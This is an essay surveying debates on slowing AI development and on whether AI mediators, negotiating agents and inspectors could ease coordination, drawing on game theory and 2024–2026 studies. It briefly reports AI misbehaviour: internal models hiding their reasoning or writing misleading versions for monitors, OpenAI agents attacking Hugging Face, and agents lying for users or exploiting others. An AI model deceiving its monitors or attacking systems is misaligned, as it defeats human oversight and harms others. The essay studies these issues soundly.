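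A pause with no research plan might only delay the danger. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He writes that studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks even one or two more years with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

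But research can also depend on agreement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, another essay by Carlsmith, argues that the time available for alignment research still matters even if AIs do most of it. If a developer does not know how to align a dangerous model, the one precaution already available is not to build it.

### The case for a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. Developers don't understand how the systems they train work inside, so they cannot choose those systems' goals precisely. Researchers usually learn from failures, but they might not survive the first failure with a superintelligence.

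They therefore want governments to stop the race by treaty instead of hoping that researchers will finish in time. Countries would put the most powerful AI chips in places that foreign inspectors could monitor, and would ban research into more powerful AI methods. If a country outside the treaty built a dangerous data centre, the members should be prepared to destroy it.

This is more practical than a ban on a computer program would usually be, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Members could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, much as members of the ozone treaty refused to sell CFCs to outsiders. Amodei has proposed a similar coalition of democracies that would share chips with members and deny them to rivals, though he wants the coalition to win the AI race as well as manage the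 risks.

Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are too great to give up, and that developers can build it safely. The concern about authoritarian states counts against a halt in democracies alone, but much less against a treaty that China also observed. The benefits are a reason to keep a halt as short as possible. Only the belief that safe development is possible challenges Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, and the two sides cannot settle that disagreement by experiment.

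A treaty would also become harder to enforce as researchers found ways to train strong models with fewer chips, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect better training methods. The financial losses would be large too. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a government that agreed to a halt would have to answer to many voters who had lost money.

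### Evidence, verification and trust

If every government and company shared Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger, a halt would be much easier to arrange, because nobody would gain by winning a race that killed them. Agreement is hard because the people involved think the danger is smaller, or don't know how large it is. A third position therefore holds that knowledge and agreement limit each other.

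In a hypothetical case, two developers can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 60. If only one races, it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 100. But whether one or both race, the result may be a disaster, in which neither wins the 100 and each loses 400.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Expected value of racing alone | How likely a rival must be to hold back before a developer does so too |
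|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | No likelihood is enough |
| 10% | 50 | More than 82% |
| 20% | 0 | More than 40% |
| 40% | −100 | More than 16% |

If the danger is 5%, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, because racing alone is worth more than the 60 it would get from mutual restraint. Above 8%, each would rather hold back if the other did, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. Better inspection can build that trust, and better evidence of danger reduces how much of it they need. An inspection scheme that raised each developer's confidence in its rival's restraint from 30% to 50% would not change what they do if both put the danger at 10%, but would be enough to make both hold back if they put it at 20%.

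The numbers are invented. Two developers may also disagree about the chance of disaster, and one that puts it at 5% will race even if its rival puts it at 40%. Evidence therefore helps most when rivals accept it too, so outside evaluators can be useful for providing evidence that both sides trust, as well as for detecting cheating.

Some events of 2026 fit this account well. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI had begun to speed up AI development around the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman also began to talk about pacing after the attack. Both men had known the theoretical arguments for years, so the new evidence seems to have influenced them. It did not persuade Trump, who called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

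Verification has also made some progress. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and by November it had begun working with them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could report whether a company was keeping its safety promises without telling rivals how capable its models were, which is the kind of information that does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

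An evaluator inside one company cannot see a secret project in another country. Even in a cooperative company, the evaluator's work may depend on unsolved alignment problems. Researchers used to watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. An agreement to stop when a model becomes deceptive would be hard to apply if nobody could reliably detect the deception.

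An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have required a developer to pause if its model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers to pause related work too. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Almost everyone can accept this principle while "sufficiently" is undefined. To make it binding, companies need tests that they all trust and a threshold that none of them can reinterpret when the result is inconvenient.

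### Agreements that cannot wait

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that legislation moves too slowly for AI. Congress can take several years to act, while he expects something like his "country of geniuses" within a year or two if present trends continue. On that forecast, a law begun in June 2026 that took three years to pass would arrive in mid-2029, at least a year after the AI it was supposed to control.

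Passing the law much earlier would also have caused problems, because nobody knew exactly what to regulate. Amodei says that Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its voluntary rules. A company following a fixed list of requirements can put nearly all of its compliance effort into things that turn out to matter little, while the list omits the largest risks. The company can revise its own list, but this would be much harder for a legislature. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, and only in 2026 proposed binding tests for the most powerful models.

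The proposed tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. In November Amodei added limits on how fast AI could improve itself. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an Institute for Progress article in Noahpinion, calls this the biggest question in the debate about pacing. A law could set up the testing body now and let it update the tests, which would save some of the years it takes to pass a new law.

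William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think the shortage of time could become much worse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would not think or negotiate ten times as fast, so they would have less time to understand each decision. AI advisers might help, but laws, elections and human deliberation would still take time.

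MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some agreements, such as a promise to share power after very advanced AI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. This is partly because a country that is likely to win has less reason to share. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. If they agree to split it equally, each still expects 50 but no longer risks getting nothing. Once one country has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 90 without the agreement and only 50 with it, so it would sign only for some other reason, such as fear of a disaster.

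An early promise to share would also make the race less dangerous, because a team that will receive part of its rival's gains has less reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues' model represents this as lower enmity. When teams are fully informed, halving enmity reduces the danger as much as halving the amount that safety precautions slow them down. The commitment problem would remain, though, because the winner may become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

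An agreement to slow down is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win, but the extra research time is most useful once the models are advanced enough to study. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement addresses this by asking the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI development, without asking anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the lack of such tools to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). Governments could develop these tools while they still disagree about when to use them, by training inspectors, tracking large shipments of chips and telling companies which safety discussions competition law allows.

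## Negotiation and agreement: whether AI can ease coordination itself

Companies and governments trying to agree on a pace for AI often don't know what the others would accept, how strong they are, or whether they will keep their word. These are gaps in knowledge, so knowledge and coordination bottlenecks may overlap. Where these gaps prevent agreement, AI might help by supplying the missing information.

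It could not have helped in the ten-country game, where each country knew every cost and benefit and still did better by staying out. Most real disputes involve both problems, and research on the causes of war offers a good way to separate them.

### Two reasons why rational countries fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins with the puzzle of why wars happen when they are costly for both sides, so that there should nearly always be a settlement both would prefer. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

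Fearon argues that rational countries miss such settlements for essentially two reasons. The first is that one side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose one country has secretly built better weapons and has an 80% chance of winning. It expects 70 from war and won't settle for less, while its rival still thinks the chances are even and won't give up more than 60. The stronger country could announce its strength, but a bluffing country would say the same. Showing the weapons might convince the rival, but could also help it defend against them.

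The second reason is a commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. One has a 70% chance of winning today but will have only a 30% chance in ten years. It expects 60 from war now, and its rival would offer 65 to avoid war. But in ten years the rival will expect 60 from war and can demand at least that much, leaving the declining country with at most 40. If most of the territory's value lies in the future, the declining country does better to fight now, unless something can hold its rival to the offer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem could lead to a pre-emptive war before one country develops a superintelligence.

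Fearon also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because countries can compensate each other. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are commitment problems. Two rivals for a throne could settle the dispute with a coin toss, for example, but only if the loser would accept the result.

### A sale between 40 and 60

A small sale shows how much a mediator could help with each problem. A seller would accept $40 for a bicycle, and a buyer would pay $60. Any price in between benefits both, but neither knows the other's limit. If the seller insists that she can't take less than $55 and the buyer insists that he can't pay more than $45, they may fail to make a deal.

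Bluffing of this kind can be sensible. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to value the bicycle at $60 or $100, and she can name only one price. If she asks for $60, she is sure to sell and gains $20. If she asks for $100, she sells only half the time but gains $60 when she does, for an average gain of $30. So she asks for $100, and a buyer who values the bicycle at $60 doesn't buy it. If he told her that $60 was his limit, she couldn't tell whether he was bluffing, because a buyer who would pay $100 could say the same.

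Suppose both tell a mediator their limits in confidence, and the mediator sets a price halfway between them. If both are honest, the price is $50. But the seller would get $55 by claiming that her limit was $50, and if both exaggerate enough, the sale fails again. The mediator can remove the incentive to exaggerate by fixing a price of $50 in advance and asking each of them to accept or refuse. This pair would accept, but a seller whose limit was $52 would refuse, even though the buyer would pay more than that.

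*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem shows that if nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal is possible, no rule can produce every worthwhile sale without giving someone a reason to lie, forcing someone into a losing deal or adding outside money. Suppose the buyer's highest acceptable price and the seller's lowest are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. A fixed price of $50 captures 75% of the possible gains on average, and the best possible rule captures 84%. That rule allows a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's, so the buyer and seller in this example, whose limits are $20 apart, would not trade.

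A more intelligent mediator would face the same constraint as long as it relied on what the two sides chose to tell it. An AI that could read each side's private records might work out each side's limits for itself. People may refuse to show such records to a human mediator, who would remember them, but they could delete an AI afterwards. They would still need to be sure that it had not passed anything on.

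Knowing both limits exactly would not help if the buyer had to pay first and the seller might not deliver. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that she will keep both the money and the bicycle, the deal is worth only 0.7 × $60 = $42 to him, so he refuses to pay $50. Once the chance is above one in three, no price is acceptable to both. A mediator could solve this by holding the money until the bicycle arrives, but understanding the parties is not enough for that. The mediator must control the money, and countries rarely give a mediator similar control over their armies.

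### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of an AI mediator dealt with opinions instead of prices. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would agree.

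Small groups, usually of five, wrote short private opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the winners by simulating a ranked-choice election. Members then ranked the statements themselves and criticised the top-ranked one, and the system wrote new versions.

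In 75 groups, the researchers also asked one randomly chosen member to act as mediator, with a bonus for writing the statement the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateur mediators.

People's opinions also changed. In the first main experiment, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the mediation may matter more than who does it. However, the machine took seconds to do what took human mediators minutes.

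Tessler and colleagues then held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

The study shows that AI can help people who don't know how much they agree, but participants had little to gain by lying, so it doesn't show how AI would handle bluffing. One result suggests how people might exploit the AI. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view the same weight. The weight rose to 36% after members criticised the statements, so anyone who noticed this would have a reason to criticise every first draft.

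In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere. They don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the result had real political consequences. They also describe its statements as proposals for further discussion, not binding policies. People can endorse a statement about fair taxes and still vote against taxes that would affect them.

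Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI to support the human relationships in democratic life. These objections are more serious for a parliament, where open disagreement gives voters a choice, than for four flat owners who need to mend a roof.

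### Delegates that sound alike

The Habermas Machine still requires people to read and write. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and takes part in discussions while the user is away. The agents propose and rank joint statements, and users can correct anything written in their name.

By the time of the report, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same content. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that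 agents' opinions partly reflect the language model instead of the user.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents overstated consensus when they repeated discussions that people had already held. A group of AI delegates may therefore reach an agreement that the people it represents would not.

### AI agents that bargain

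Bergemann and colleagues tested AI agents on the same problem as the bicycle sale. Five models bargained in every possible pairing over 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in all. Each agent had a secret price limit, and each pair had up to ten rounds to reach a deal. A worthwhile deal existed for 400 of the 600 products.

When a deal was possible, the agents reached one in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and its role. They could look up past prices, which hinted at the other side's limit. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest seller. It opened at about three times its own limit, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded quickly. It captured 77% of the gains when it sold and still closed more deals than the other sellers, so skilled bluffing does not have to prevent agreement.

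Some agents also agreed to deals they should have refused. When no worthwhile deal existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum price 11.5% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones make this mistake less often. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts where only the buyer knew the level of demand. The weakest models accepted losing contracts in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest never did.

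Liang and Xu's agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds when theory predicted 1.25. If each round of delay shrinks the gains, as the researchers assumed, the extra rounds wasted 21% to 34% of the possible total. The researchers treat this as a stress test. AI agents can complete a round in seconds, so the real loss might be tiny.

In one experiment, researchers told each AI agent how patient to be, and those instructions explained 90% of the variation in which agent got the better terms. A company can tell its agent to be as patient as it likes, regardless of what delay costs the company. This is in effect an automated bluff, and neither company gains much if both use it.

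Agents that share a resource have to restrain themselves as well as reach a deal. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave five AI agents a simulated lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to 100 tonnes, so together they could take 50 tonnes a month forever. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best model preserved its shared resources in fewer than 54% of runs. They failed mainly because they didn't work out the long-term effects of their actions. Newer models should be better at this.

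But better reasoning can also help an agent see how to take advantage of others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents pay into a shared fund. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, struggled to cooperate, while some simpler models kept contributing.

### Matching proposals to obstacles

The main proposals for using AI to help people agree each address a different obstacle. One obstacle is transaction cost, the time and money it takes to reach a deal.

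| Proposal | Obstacle it mainly addresses | What could still prevent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents bargain for many people | Transaction cost | Free riding |
| An AI mediator hears each side in confidence | Private information | The sides lie to it or don't trust it |
| AI checks whether countries are keeping a treaty | Verification | Countries refuse access or won't punish cheating |
| Both sides let a system they have inspected carry out the deal | Commitment | One side switches it off |
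| AI delegates take part in democratic decisions | Transaction cost and private information | Delegates misrepresent their users, or voters want different things |
| AI makes everyone much richer | Conflicting aims | Some aims have little to do with wealth |

The evidence that AI can ease coordination is strongest for transaction costs. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. After short interviews with their users, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, though one bought its user a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. The median price was $12, so many of these trades would hardly have been worth an hour of haggling.

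Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model in parallel versions of the market. As a seller, the stronger model earned $2.68 more for the same item, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. People rated the deals equally fair whichever model had made them, so they might not notice if their agent was losing them money.

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind suggested in 2025 that such agents could settle disputes among large numbers of people. Suppose smoke from a factory costs each of 10,000 residents $30 a year, or $300,000 in total, and a filter would cost $100,000 a year. The filter is worth buying, but if negotiating takes $50 of each resident's time, nobody will bother. If an agent can negotiate for $1 per resident, each could pay $11 ($10 for the filter and $1 for the agent) to avoid $30 of harm.

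Each resident could also save the $11 by having their agent say that the smoke doesn't bother them. Among 10,000 people, one person's refusal to pay would hardly affect whether the factory got its filter. A loyal agent might make the false claim without being asked, so the agents would remove the transaction cost but not the free riding. A city council could avoid the problem by requiring the filter or taxing everyone to pay for it.

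### Inspectors and binding promises

In another essay, Carlsmith suggests that AI could help to enforce limits on AI development through "highly trustworthy and privacy-preserving inspection capacity". Eric Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes a broader proposal called structured transparency. Countries would negotiate exactly what an inspection system may reveal, and use automatic redaction and limits on questions to protect everything else. An AI might confirm that a factory makes no missiles, for instance, without revealing what it does make.

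Verification eases a commitment problem by reducing the expected gain from breaking a promise. Suppose a country gains 10 by cheating on a treaty and loses 30 if the others catch it and respond. If they have a 20% chance of catching it, its expected loss is 6, so cheating is worthwhile. If AI raises the chance to 60%, the expected loss is 18, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. But even certain detection won't deter cheating if the others won't respond.

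Nuclear test bans show that poor verification can limit what countries agree to, but that improving it does not guarantee a wider agreement. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which offered no more than three. The instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty they signed that year banned tests only in the air, in space and under water. Detection has since improved greatly, and a global network picked up all six of North Korea's declared tests. Yet a treaty banning all tests, open for signature since 1996, is still not in force because countries including the United States and China have not ratified it.

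An AI inspector would also raise false alarms. If one of the 10,000 sites it monitored was cheating, and it wrongly flagged one innocent site in 1,000, it would flag about ten innocent sites for every guilty one, and people would have to investigate them all. Both sides would also have to trust the AI, which is difficult while nobody can reliably confirm that an advanced model behaves as its developers intend.

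AI might also make promises more binding. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who hand their decisions to programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate if the other program was identical to it, and refuse otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. Companies could use something similar for payments between their agents. The approach is less convincing for governments, because a government that controls the computer can replace the program after the other side has done its part.

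### AI in democratic government

A democracy can make decisions that bind people who disagree with them, because the losing side of a vote usually accepts the result. AI could therefore be useful without getting everyone to agree, by helping governments learn what people want and helping people keep track of what governments do.

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andy Hall imagines AI delegates that watch council meetings, comment on proposed rules and suggest how to vote. This would give a voice to people who have no time for politics. But Hall found in experiments that small changes in wording could reverse an AI's voting recommendations. Hall also worries that AI companies control the delegates, so a delegate might not pursue a complaint against the company that built it.

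When Hall asked agents with different goals to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done. Making it easier to take part in politics may also produce more objections and amendments than anyone can handle, unless someone limits debate.

The same technology that gathers people's views can also persuade them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested political chatbots on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If every party uses such a chatbot before a consultation, an AI that summarises the public's views may mostly be repeating the parties' campaign messages.

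Taiwan has had some success with a simpler tool, Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on one another's comments and finds statements that win support in otherwise opposed groups (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026, *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*). Taiwan built such methods into its government after mass protests in 2014. Weyl and colleagues warn that today's AI agents are not ready to represent people in dealings with strangers, because they help so readily that others can trick them into revealing their users' secrets. They suggest that agents build trust as people do, starting with small exchanges and keeping a record of who proved reliable.

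### Disputes with no deal to find

If the seller's lowest price is $70 and the buyer's highest is $60, no deal is possible. An honest mediator can save them time by telling them so. In politics, too, some people want opposite things, and Hall accepts that no amount of intelligence can undo conflicts of values.

A payment can sometimes make a deal possible, and Drexler thinks AI could make such payments much easier by making the world far richer. His argument assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to a country. Suppose two countries each have wealth of 1 today and could share 1,000 if they cooperated. One of them could accept 500, or gamble on seizing 900. The step from 500 to 900 is worth less than a tenth as much as the step from 1 to 500, so the country should refuse the gamble if the chance of ending up back at 1 is more than about 9%.

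This is a good reason to avoid reckless competition for wealth, but it assumes that countries care about how much they have rather than whether they have more than their rivals. Drexler acknowledges that abundance does not solve the problem of security. A rich country may still fear an equally rich neighbour, because the neighbour could spend its wealth on weapons. Inspections and better defences might reduce that fear, but they would do little when two governments both want to control the same holy city or each insist on being the stronger.
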